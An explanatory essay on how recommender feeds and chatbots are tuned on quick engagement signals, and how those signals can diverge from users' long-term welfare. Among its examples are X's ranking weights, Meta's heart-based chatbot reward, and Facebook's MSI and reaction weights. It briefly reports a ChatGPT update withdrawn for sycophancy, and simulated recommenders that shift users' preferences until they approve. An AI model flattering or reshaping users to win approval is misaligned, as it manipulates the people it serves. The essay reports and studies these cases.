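# Short-term engagement signals and long-term user welfare in recommender systems and chatbots

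## What do feeds and chatbots measure about their users?

A recommender system is software that picks which videos, posts or products to show each person, usually in a feed that lists the most promising items first. A chatbot such as ChatGPT writes its own answers. The companies that run these products adjust them using data on how people react. Most of that data arrives quickly, such as clicks, likes, minutes watched and thumbs-up ratings on answers. Effects on a person's life can take weeks or years to appear and are much harder to record.

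In a 2021 post on YouTube's blog, Cristos Goodrow, who had spent over a decade building the site's recommendation system, wrote that he had sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have used the site to learn a language or improve his cooking. He clicked and kept watching, so the recommendations had done well by any measure available that night. The viewing log did not record whether he regretted it the next morning.

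Chatbots can also produce a gap between what users approve of now and what benefits them later, sometimes with more at stake. Someone who asks whether to quit a job might give a thumbs-up to a warm and confident yes, but it may take a year to find out whether the advice was good. People do act on such advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites work by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations.

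### How a feed puts posts in order

X (2026), the social network that used to be Twitter, published the code behind its main feed, which makes it a convenient example. The system first gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from the rest of the site, and drops duplicates, old posts and posts by blocked authors. A model then takes the user's past likes, replies and shares as input and predicts, for each remaining post, the probability of fifteen different actions. Liking, replying and lingering on the post are among them, and so are muting the author and reporting the post. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by the total:

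Score = w₁ × P(action 1) + w₂ × P(action 2) + … + w₁₅ × P(action 15)

A formula of this kind is called a value model. It gives positive weights to actions the company wants more of and negative weights to signs of annoyance. Social Media Today's *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (2026) listed the main weights as of August 2026. Copying a post's link added about 20 points, a reply 5 and a like 0.5, while a tap on "not interested" subtracted 43 and a report 234. The table applies those weights to three imaginary posts, using made-up probabilities.

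| Post | Like (0.5) | Reply (5) | Copy link (20) | "Not interested" (−43) | Report (−234) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry political post | 6% | 8% | 1% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.341 |
| Friend's holiday photo | 20% | 2% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.177 |
| Long explainer | 8% | 1% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.164 |

The political post scores 0.030 + 0.400 + 0.200 − 0.172 − 0.117 = 0.341, so it ranks first. The holiday photo is more than three times as likely to get a like but ranks second, because a like has a tenth of the weight of a reply. The order is also sensitive to small changes in the predictions. If the model estimated the chance of a report at 0.15% instead of 0.05%, the political post would score 0.107 and rank last.

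A good deal depends on the weights, which people at the company choose and often change. Mick, a user who reads each code release, reported in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the penalty for "not interested" rose from 43.2 points in August to 55.72 by about the start of December. Other platforms don't use one fixed set of weights for everybody. Beaupré, a YouTube director, said in PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says* that time spent may matter more on a television, and a like or dislike more on a phone, where tapping is easier. Real formulas are also longer than the one above. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) report in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, a summary of a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, that formulas often have hundreds of additional terms or adjustments. In X's published version,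 though, every term is a forecast of what the user will do on seeing the post.

### How a company tunes a chatbot

A chatbot generates its answers rather than selecting from existing posts. Its developer first trains a language model to predict text, using a very large collection of writing (pre-training), and then shapes how it answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps. OpenAI published it after withdrawing an April 2025 update that had made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with users, praise them or validate their feelings.

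The model first trains on example answers that people or earlier models wrote. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt and each answer receives several scores, called reward signals. Training then makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely. OpenAI's considerations include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. Each signal has a weight, much as each action does in a feed, and the mix shapes the model's behaviour.

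A company can't wait for a real person to react to every answer a model writes in training, so it trains a second model to predict the reaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how Meta did this. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can hold a finger on an answer to leave a heart, but only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get one. The team collected a million answers, raised the share with hearts to 10% so that the predictor had enough to learn from, and trained it to estimate how likely a new answer was to get a heart. During tuning, the chatbot wrote four answers to each prompt, and the team used the predictor's scores to select which to train on.

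Meta gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, and scored both with models trained on expert annotators' judgements. The weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the version. Each goal had its own set of prompts, so the weights set how hard training pushed towards each one, whereas a feed adds all its signals into a single score for each post. A platform can also change a feed's weights and re-sort the same posts immediately, but a chatbot's reward signal takes effect during training and changes what the chatbot writes to everyone, including the great majority of users who never leave a heart.

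### From the click to the following year

The signals a company could use arrive at very different speeds, and each has its own gap.

| Signal | Typical delay | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Click | Seconds | Whether the item lived up to its title |
| Watch time | Minutes | Whether the viewer was glad to have spent it |
| Rating (like, heart, thumbs-up) | Seconds to minutes | People who never rate; anything the user finds out later |
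| Survey answer about one item | Minutes to days | Effects that build up over many items |
| Return next week | One to two weeks | Why the person came back |
| Activity after a year | A year | Why, again, and which of the year's changes made the difference |
| Well-being | Weeks to years | The cause, unless there is a comparison group |

Goodrow illustrated the first gap with a tennis fan who clicks on what looks like Wimbledon footage but finds a person in a bedroom talking about the match. A click is still some evidence that a user valued an item, but it is weaker evidence than other actions. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2020) tried to estimate how much each action on Twitter reveals about whether a user valued a tweet, on the assumption that nobody values a tweet they mark "See less often". It found that a retweet was stronger evidence than a reply, and a reply stronger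 than a click.

Slow signals have a different problem, which is that people drop out before the follow-up. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with fictional characters, and invited them back about a year later. Only 439 completed the second survey, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots altogether. People who return may differ from those who don't, so the study had to apply a statistical correction.

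Cunningham and colleagues sort what platforms measure into six kinds:

- Engagement is an action a user takes on an item, such as a click, a like, a comment or time spent watching. A thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer fits here too.
- Retention is the active choice to use the product, counted for example as daily or monthly active users.
- A quality metric is a score for the item itself, whoever is looking at it. Spam scores are one example.
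- An item-level survey asks about one item: was this post worth your time?
- A user-level survey asks about a person's experience of the whole product, or about their attitudes and state of mind.
- A user control is a setting or button that affects what the person sees later, such as "follow", "block" or "see less like this". Reports count here as well.

X's formula therefore mixes engagement with predicted use of controls. A small fraction of users produces most of the clicks, likes and blocks, so both kinds of signal over-represent the most active users. A platform can avoid this by surveying a random sample, but it then has answers for very few people and items. Of the six kinds of signal, only the user-level survey comes close to measuring how someone's life is going, and only if the questions are about their life rather than the product.

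### What it means to say that a platform maximizes something

YouTube's help pages give one goal of its algorithm as "Maximize long-term viewer satisfaction". That could be true in several senses, which Cunningham and colleagues separate into four levels of objective:

- A topline objective is a total that a team or the whole company tries to raise, such as daily active users or revenue.
- A holdback objective is a team's goal over 6 to 12 months, which the company checks against users who did not get the team's new features.
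- A launch objective is the result that helps decide whether a feature goes out, usually from an experiment of one or two weeks.
- A value function objective is a term in the ranking formula, such as the predicted probability of a click.

A company can sincerely aim for user satisfaction and still rank items by predicted clicks, on the theory that clicks lead to satisfaction. Clicks are then a proxy, a measurable substitute for satisfaction. YouTube's ranking system does include a measure of satisfaction, since Goodrow wrote that it predicts how each viewer would answer a survey about a video. That alone doesn't establish which measure YouTube prioritizes when deciding whether to launch a change that improves satisfaction but reduces watch time, or the reverse.

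Companies base launch decisions largely on A/B tests, in which they give two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compare the results. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference between large groups very probably comes from the version. Han and colleagues tested three weights on predicted hearts, each on a separate group with at least a million prompts, and compared how often people left a heart. OpenAI tries a candidate model on a small number of users and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between side-by-side answers, and patterns of use.

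One or two weeks is long enough to count reactions like these but often too short for habits to change. Facebook once gave some users a feed closer to time order, and their time on the site was down 3% after 10 days and still falling when the experiment ended, according to documents that Cunningham and colleagues cite. In a separate 2020 experiment with a similar kind of feed, time on Facebook fell by an average of 20% over three months. The two designs differed, so duration alone does not explain the gap between 3% and 20%, but the first experiment's ten-day result would have been a poor guide to its longer-term effect.

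To measure longer-term effects, some companies keep a holdout group of users who stay on an old version for months or years while everyone else gets the new one. Twitter began one in 2016 for its time-ordered feed, and researchers could still use it in 2022, when they reported that its members saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Because holdouts compare one set of users with another, they miss effects that reach both groups, such as writers changing what they post to suit the new ranking.

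### Approval, retention and welfare

Feeds and chatbots measure three things about their users that are easy to confuse. Approval is the user's reaction in the moment, such as a like or a thumbs-up. Retention is whether the user chooses to come back. User welfare is how well the user's life goes, by their own considered judgement or by measures of well-being.

Approval and retention tend to rise together, though the correlation is modest. Han and colleagues counted a Meta AI user as retained if the person was active between days 8 and 14 after first using it. When the share of answers with a heart on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of retention were 8% higher, after adjusting for how much the person had used the chatbot that day. This doesn't show whether users were better off, because someone may open an app every day and wish they didn't, or stop using a chatbot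 because it solved their problem.

Welfare is also harder to define than a return visit, and it can be understood in at least three ways. One is considered preference, which is what a person would want after thinking it over. The usual evidence for this is stated preference, or what people say they want when asked. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants chose which values they wanted their Twitter feed to favour, and the resulting order had no correlation with the order of their existing feed. However, people can also ask for a worthier feed than they would enjoy or keep reading.

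Another measure is reported well-being, which researchers collect by asking people how they feel or how satisfied they are with their lives. Timing matters as much for these reports as it does for clicks. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) collected happiness ratings right after people had talked with a chatbot or written in a journal, and found a benefit from the chatbot. Such a rating reflects welfare more closely than a thumbs-up does, but it is collected almost as soon. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomized trial with students, tracked mood, loneliness, belonging and resilience over time.

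The remaining approach is to measure health and functioning, including sleep, symptoms of depression, and whether someone keeps up with work and friends. Other people can check some of this, which helps when a user's own report is unreliable. The approaches can give conflicting results. A student who stays up talking to a chatbot might feel less lonely but sleep worse, and there is no formula for weighing one against the other.

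Even after choosing a measure, a company needs answers from many users to detect the effect of a ranking change. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. A standard deviation is the usual measure of how much people differ from one another. By the standard calculation, an experiment needs about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, and four times as many for an effect half that size.

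## Why can a quick signal point away from a user's interests?

Companies that tune their products on quick signals rely on those signals to track users' welfare. They often do, since people click on good films more than on bad ones. But signals and welfare can diverge for several reasons, some of which would affect even a company that only wanted to make its users happy.

### Sorting by a mixture of value and temptation

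Suppose a video's predicted engagement, s, is the sum of its value to the viewer, v, and its temptation, t, which covers everything else that makes people click or keep watching, such as a shocking title. Measure all three as differences from the average video. A company that knows only s can estimate v with this formula:

E[v | s] = s × cov(v, s) / var(s)

The left side is the value to expect from a video with score s. Variance (var) is the square of the standard deviation, and covariance (cov) measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. The formula is exact if v and t follow a joint normal distribution; otherwise, it gives the best straight-line estimate. Because s = v + t, cov(v, s) equals var(v) + cov(v, t), and var(s) equals var(v) + var(t) + 2cov(v, t).

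If value has a standard deviation of 1 and temptation a standard deviation of 2, videos differ more in how tempting they are than in how good they are.

| | No correlation between v and t | Correlation of −0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| cov(v, t) | 0 | −1.2 |
| cov(v, s) | 1 | −0.2 |
| var(s) | 5 | 2.6 |
| Slope, cov(v, s) / var(s) | 0.2 | −0.08 |
| Average value of the top 1% by score | +1.19 | −0.33 |

If how good a video is and how tempting it is are uncorrelated, sorting by engagement helps a little. A video that scores 5 points above average will typically be 1 point better and 4 points more tempting. If the correlation is −0.6, so that better videos tend to be less tempting, a video with the same score will typically be about 0.4 points worse than average, and viewers would do better with a random selection than with the top 1%.

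The slope is negative only when the correlation is below −0.5, which is minus the ratio of the two standard deviations. If videos varied as much in value as in temptation, no correlation could make the slope negative. A full reversal therefore requires fairly special conditions, while a weakened signal only requires that people sometimes click for reasons unrelated to value. A company can't tell from engagement data alone which case it is in, because it observes s but not v.

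A score can also work at first and then stop working. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) describes a recommender whose designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but score only the first two because the others are hard to measure. All four compete for limited attention and space, which the paper represents by requiring their squares to add up to no more than 100. The system starts from a time-ordered or random feed that does well on diversity and well-being. At first, raising revenue and quality takes little away from the other two, so the total benefit rises and an early test of the score would have been encouraging. Further gains reduce diversity and well-being by more than they add, and the total falls. The best possible total is 20, with 5 of each. Maximizing only revenue and quality leads to about 7.1 of each and none of the other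 two, for a total of 14.1.

### When people watch more than they want to

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who notices a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host could refill it, but the guest may be hoping someone will move the bowl. The paper's model assumes the platform wants only to please its users, so any failure to do so doesn't come from pursuing profit.

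In the model, an impulsive self ("system 1") and a deliberate self ("system 2") share control of a session. Each item appeals to the impulsive self with probability p, and the person then moves on to the next item without thinking. Otherwise, the deliberate self decides whether to stay. After each item, the deliberate self still wants more with probability q. Items are worth v̄ on average to it while it wants more, and nothing once it has had enough. Each item takes time that would otherwise be worth W to the person. The deliberate self also decides whether to open the app, and correctly anticipates how much the impulsive self will prolong the session. The mix of items stays the same throughout the session.

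A session therefore has a wanted part, which lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and an overrun of p/(1 − p) items:

Expected items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Expected net value = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net value would be negative, the person stays away. Here are some examples with W = 1:

| Feed | q | p | v̄ | Items per session | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
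| Interesting for longer | 8/9 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Padded out | 8/9 | 0 | 1.5 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Hard to put down | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| Harder still | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2 | 0 (stays away) | 0 |

Three of these feeds produce nine-item sessions, so session length can't distinguish between them, but only one improves on the starting point. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the feed with the longest sessions differs from the feed with the most value, the longest-session feed either is more "moreish" (p is higher) or holds people's interest for longer but gives them less per item, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. The second problem can occur even without an impulsive self. But if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximizing session length gives users close to the best result available.

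Moreish content can also be more enjoyable. If v̄ in the starting feed rose by the same amount as p, net value would peak at about 6.5 when p reached 0.55, with sessions of about 6 items. A company that maximized session length would raise both further, until sessions reached 14.5 items. At that point net value is zero, and any further increase makes the user quit. This may explain why some heavy users suddenly delete their accounts.

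A company could learn more by surveying people after their sessions. If q is greater than p, very long sessions mostly reflect interest, and beyond some length more time goes with more value. If p is greater than q, very long sessions are mostly overrun, and beyond some length more time goes with less value. Longer sessions combined with fewer visitors are a warning sign, because the deliberate self decides whether to open the app. Retention is therefore better evidence than session length in this model, but the model leaves out habit, and people may open an app by habit without deliberating.

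### Which item people pick

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, look at what people choose rather than how long they stay. Each item has some "enrichment", meaning whatever the person really wants from it, and some temptation. The person compares the recommended items with one outside option, such as another app or going to bed, and takes whichever has the highest choice score:

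Choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

In the paper's simulations, λ, the weight on enrichment, is typically about 0.25, so temptation counts three times as much as enrichment. A documentary with enrichment 8 and temptation 2 scores 3.5, so a person chooses it over scrolling through another app, which has enrichment 1 and temptation 4 and scores 3.25. If a gossip clip with enrichment 1 and temptation 9 is also recommended, it scores 7, so the person watches it instead and the enrichment they get falls from 8 to 1. In standard theory, an extra recommendation can't do this harm because people can ignore it.

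Recommending only enriching things also fails. A four-hour classic with enrichment 10 and no temptation scores 2.5, so the person goes back to scrolling. One of the paper's authors once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD from Netflix, returned it unwatched four months later and then saw it on a 15-hour flight. The best recommendation therefore depends on what the person would do otherwise. For someone about to gamble online, Anwar and colleagues suggest a science show entertaining enough to compete with gambling. For a student who should be revising, they suggest something dull enough that the student goes back to revising.

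In a test on 1,000 simulated users, this strategy gave users more enrichment than ranking by clicks, ratings, temptation or enrichment alone. When the outside options were tempting but poor, even ranking purely by temptation did better than ranking by enrichment, because it kept users away from something worse. The simulated users behaved as the model assumes, so the test mostly shows that the strategy works if the model is right. A further test used real film ratings from MovieLens, but the researchers had to simulate the record of which recommended films people had seen and passed over. The model fits services where people choose a film or video better than it fits feeds where seeing a post is already consuming it.

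Engagement can mislead even when people always choose what is best for them. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models such users on a platform that offers two items at a time. Apart from some random variation, a popular item is worth 1 to everyone, while a niche item with, for example, 1% of users as fans is worth 99 to each fan and −1 to everyone else. A click on either item counts the same. People who see two popular items choose one of them about 84% of the time, so discovering that someone is a fan can raise engagement by at most 16 percentage points, however much they love the niche item.

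When fans of niche items are rare enough, a platform gets the most engagement by showing only popular items, so it never learns who the fans are. The paper compares this with a mixed policy that starts with one item of each type and drops the niche items for users who don't pick them. If the platform gives each round 90% of the weight of the one before, the mixed policy lowers engagement by 1.2% and raises users' total value by 51.1%. The gain is this large mainly because the paper assumes that the rarer the fans are, the more they value niche items. The direction of the result is easier to believe than the 51%, since click counts don't measure how much users value what they click.

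### Harm that arrives late

So far we have assumed that an item's value is fixed when a person consumes it, but some of its effects come later. These later effects are hard to use in training because there are few measurements of them. Someone who looks at 200 posts a day produces 18,000 sets of immediate reactions in 90 days, and perhaps one answer to a well-being survey at the end. That answer also depends on things other than the posts, such as the person's job, health and the weather.

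Tracing a late effect to its source is even harder. A whole ranking change might have an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, which an experiment could detect with about 6,300 people per group. If one type of post caused a hundredth of that effect, detecting it would take about 63 million per group. Chatbots have the same problem. A person who quits a job after asking a chatbot has probably also talked to friends and family. If it goes badly, nobody can say how much the answer contributed, whereas any thumbs-up the person gave it is in the data from the first day.

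A quick signal is biased because it leaves out later effects, so training treats an item that is pleasant now and harmful later the same as one that is simply pleasant. Random noise, by contrast, would only slow learning. A company can look for a surrogate, an early measurement that predicts the later outcome, but the prediction must also hold for new versions of the product.

Another remedy is to train the system to maximize total reward over a longer period. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with clickbait, which gets a better reaction today but makes people trust the recommendations less. A system that looks one step ahead always picks clickbait, while one that plans further ahead avoids it. According to the paper, YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. However, this works only if the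 later harm eventually lowers the reward, so a longer horizon makes no difference if someone sleeps badly for months but watches just as much.

### Changing what the user wants

Longer horizons also let the system raise its score by changing the person. In another example from the same paper, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, and showing him one scores −100. But seeing it makes him like them, and each later one scores +100. A system that plans three or more steps ahead will convert him, after which he approves. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the system adds up a person's reactions over time and its recommendations affect those reactions.

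In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested the idea on simulated users whose preferences drifted towards what they expected to see. The researchers compared a short-sighted recommender with one trained for long-term engagement, and judged the items users chose against their preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations.

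| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Preferences at the start | Preferences under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, also trained on the other two standards | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender scores best on the only measure a company would normally observe, and worst on the other two. Training on all three largely fixed this, though it reduced engagement somewhat. But the researchers deliberately built a setting that rewarded shifting users' preferences, and they wrote that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence real recommenders have on preferences. The simulation shows that the incentive can be strong enough to matter, but it isn't evidence that any actual feed has shifted its users' preferences.

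Judging a system by what the person wanted at the start can lock people in. If Bob begins as a conspiracy theorist and later has doubts, the system should lead him back to his original beliefs under this rule. Judging by what he wants at the end is worse, because it rewards any influence that he comes to accept. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules in their 2024 paper and find that each either permits influence most people would object to or is too cautious to be useful. Their most careful rule allows a policy only if every version of the person would prefer it to doing nothing. No policy meets that test in Bob's case, so the system must do nothing.

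### Is it paternalism to look past behaviour?

All these arguments except that of Besbes and colleagues rely on the assumption that a person's interests can differ from what they choose in the moment. Many economists would start from the opposite assumption, known as revealed preference, that choices are the best evidence of what people want. There are good reasons for this. People can easily ask for worthier videos in a survey than they would watch, because answering doesn't commit them to spending an evening on those videos. People also know things about their lives that a company doesn't. For someone who has spent the day caring for a sick parent, two hours of silly clips may be exactly right, and engineers who label the clips "temptation" are putting their own taste ahead of hers. Even if she regrets it the next morning, that doesn't show she chose badly, because she is no longer tired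 and can easily think she should have studied Spanish instead.

The models can't be used to answer this objection because they already assume an answer to it. Kleinberg and colleagues say that they treat the deliberate self's preferences as the person's actual ones. Some other replies don't depend on that assumption.

One reason is that people's choices often conflict. The same person may scroll until one in the morning, set a time limit the next day and delete the app in March. If choices reveal preferences, all three of these do, but the session log contains only the scrolling. Experiments can measure how often people choose to restrict themselves. Anwar and colleagues cite an example of conflicting choices from DVD rental, where researchers found that Quickflix customers watched films in a different order from the order they had requested them in.

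If a feed has changed what a user wants, the user's later clicks can't show that the change was good for them. Not every change of taste is suspect, since people also learn to like jazz from recommendations, but someone has to judge which changes are acceptable.

A feed has to be in some order, so ranking by clicks is also a decision made on behalf of users. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* argues that designers should state what they value rather than leave it implicit in the signals. Anwar and colleagues describe this as a choice of which self to serve, and suggest letting users decide at the start between an engagement-based feed and one aimed at enrichment. They predict that users would always choose enrichment, because the deliberate self would be choosing. This prediction follows from their model, but they have no data on it. Deciding at the start also gives the deliberate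 self authority over the same person when exhausted later, so the objection still applies. A setting that people can change whenever they like would be easier to defend.

The charge of paternalism is also much weaker when a company stops promoting something than when it hides it. Not promoting something leaves every option open, so someone who believes that people know their own interests has little reason to object. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) simulated people choosing where to go in their free time. A standard recommender left 39.7% of them worse off than if they had chosen for themselves, and 43.8% better off. Rules that held back doubtful suggestions, or replaced them with safer ones, cut the share left worse off to about 31%. The simulation used invented people in a simplified city, so these percentages are weak evidence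 about real travellers.

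## What did platforms put in place of clicks?

Until 2012, YouTube chose which videos to show beside its player and on its homepage largely by how many clicks they drew. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) compares this to suggesting a television show because many people had flipped past it while channel surfing. That year, the company made watch time the main signal, though clicks still counted.

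Views immediately fell by 20%, according to Goodrow's post on YouTube's blog. YouTube's *Why We Focus on Watch Time* (2012) reports an immediate rise in total viewing time. If both sources describe the same change, the average view became more than 25% longer. Cunningham and colleagues write that retention also rose in the long run, but the Goodrow post they cite gives no figure for it.

YouTube wanted to lengthen the whole session, so a video did well if people watched other videos after it. The company took longer viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they found, and noted that it also earned video makers more money. But sessions can also grow because videos are hard to put down, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. Arab News reported in *YouTube sharpens how it recommends videos despite fears of isolating users* (2017) that Jim McFadden, a YouTube engineer, had a similar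 worry. He thought too many people saw their nightly hours of sports highlights and comedy clips as a waste. He had also watched a speech by the novelist David Foster Wallace that he thought was very good, and realized that YouTube's data barely recorded how much he liked it.

In January 2017, YouTube began using surveys to fill this gap. It asked nearly 10% of users about videos they had watched, and in one version the answers ranged from "one of the best" to "one of the worst". It also gave less weight to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which people use for different purposes. YouTube's main goal was still to maximize viewing time.

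By 2021, YouTube was measuring what it calls valued watchtime, which counts the time a viewer spends on a video only if they rate it four or five stars out of five. The metric still counts minutes, so if a viewer gives two videos four stars each, the one they watched longer adds more.

### Facebook's points for interaction

Facebook was worried that comments, likes and reshares had fallen during 2017, and staff suspected that professionally made video was part of the cause. In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that the main feed, News Feed, would favour interaction with friends and family. He cited research suggesting that such interaction was better for well-being than passive viewing, and said he expected people to spend less time on the site.

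Facebook called its new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Much of what is publicly known about it comes from internal documents that reached the press in 2021, many of them through Frances Haugen, a former employee. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, used such documents to show that the company also had a less public motive for the change, which was its fear that people might eventually stop using Facebook if engagement kept declining.

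Staff had little more than a month to choose the weights. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive (Metz, *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, 2021). They also studied experiments in which some posts got a few more likes or comments, to predict how much more people would post after receiving each kind of feedback. The weights therefore partly reflected what would keep people posting rather than what they found meaningful.

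| Interaction | Points in early 2018 |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it had at least about five words, and a kind comment earned the same points as an insult. Facebook could then multiply the points by a number that depended on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. If interactions between friends counted in full, a holiday photo with 100 likes from friends would earn 100 points. A quarrel in which strangers exchanged twelve significant comments, worth 30 points each, would earn 12 × 30 × 0.3 = 108.

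By the company's own measures, the change mostly worked. Tests in August 2018 found that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users, while time on the platform declined. The evidence on what users thought is mixed. In a 2018 comparison with a holdout group, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%, while general well-being did not change. But when Facebook surveyed users repeatedly that summer, many said their feeds had got worse.

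Publishers and political parties noticed that the new ranking favoured divisive and negative posts. Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race, while BuzzFeed's posts on self-care and animals did poorly. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the party's posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change. Parties in Spain told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

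These accounts have weaknesses. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13%, so it had a commercial reason to complain, and a political party may prefer to blame an algorithm for tactics it chose itself. Facebook's spokesman also pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades. But the company's data scientists found a similar pattern in November 2018 in links from BuzzFeed and 13 other publishers, where posts with more negative comments got more clicks. If publishers did respond by writing angrier posts, a comparison with a holdout group would have missed much of the effect.

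### How Facebook revised the weights

Facebook changed the value it assigned to emoji reactions several times, according to *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, Washington Post, 2021). The figures below are multiples of the value of a like.

| Reaction | 2017 | 2018 cut | 2020, first cut | Autumn 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Love, sad | 5 | 4 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Angry | 5 | 4 | 1.5 | 0 |

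In 2019, Facebook data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on posts with misinformation, toxic content or low-quality news. Staff proposed lower weights for angry reactions that year, but managers rejected a worldwide change because they did not want to treat some emotions as better than others. One employee, however, noted that posts that make people angry might be essential to protests against corrupt governments. Zuckerberg had told users they could use the angry reaction to show dislike, although clicking it made Facebook show more posts of the same kind.

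Facebook users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes. Even at five points each, angry reactions added about 2.1 billion points, or 3% of what likes contributed. The weight could still matter a great deal for the posts where those reactions were concentrated. After Facebook cut it to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and were just as active.

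Other revisions did involve a trade-off with engagement. One part of the formula, "downstream MSI", raised a post's score if people were likely to comment on it or share it further along a chain of reshares. Reducing it for political and health posts lowered the spread of false content in early tests, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. When staff proposed extending the change to other subjects, Zuckerberg was open to a test. But according to a colleague's notes, he would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact", even though MSI had begun as a proxy for healthier use of Facebook.

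Demotions also failed because some posts scored too high for a demotion to matter. Facebook often halved the score of a post that its systems judged to be bad, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. The average was a few hundred, but a few posts scored as high as a billion, and half a billion was still enough to put a post at the top of the feed.

### Turning survey answers into a ranking signal

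Another approach is to ask people about individual posts. By 2015, Facebook was using surveys to judge viral posts (Tas and Chiraphadhanakul, 2015, *Using Surveys to Better Understand Viral Stories*). In 2019 it began asking whether a post was "worth your time". *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (Sethuraman, Vallmitjana and Levin, 2019) announced that Facebook would use predicted answers to help rank links from May of that year, and photos and videos from August.

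Gupta (2021), in *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking*, explained that Facebook used these answers because people mostly gave them outside their immediate reaction to a post. Facebook then planned to ask users whether posts were inspirational and which topics they wanted to see less of, since many had complained about too much politics. Engagement remained one of many signals.

No company can ask about every post, so it has to predict most of the answers. The process usually goes like this:

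1. The company chooses viewing sessions at random. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Retentive Relevance* (2026), who work at Meta, Facebook's parent company, showed their surveys whether or not the person had watched the video. Otherwise the sample would have left out everything people skip.
2. It asks one question about the item. Meta's recent version of "Was this video worth your time?" has five answers, from "completely" to "not at all".
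3. It corrects for who replies. If 4% of heavy users answer but only 1% of light users, each light user's answer counts four times as much.
4. It trains a model to predict the answer from data that exist for every view, such as the topic, the viewer's history and the predicted chance of a like.
5. It compares the predictions with answers that it held back from training. YouTube does this continuously.
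6. It gives the prediction a weight and adds it to the value model. In a formula like X's, this would be a sixteenth term, w₁₆ × P(says it was worth their time).

The finished model can score every item for every user, including people who have never answered a survey, but it relies largely on their behaviour. If two people have the same viewing history and only one regrets it, the model will make similar predictions for both unless other data distinguishes them.

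Answers are also scarce. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, shows its questionnaire on about 0.5% of video views, and users respond to fewer than 2% of those questionnaires, which is less than one answer per 10,000 views. The correction for non-response adjusts only for differences the company can measure, such as age or how often people use the app. If annoyed users are less likely to answer than contented ones of the same age and habits, the survey will still make the feed look better than it is. According to *USM* (2024), which describes a survey system at TikTok, recommenders tend to neglect negative feedback because it is scarce.

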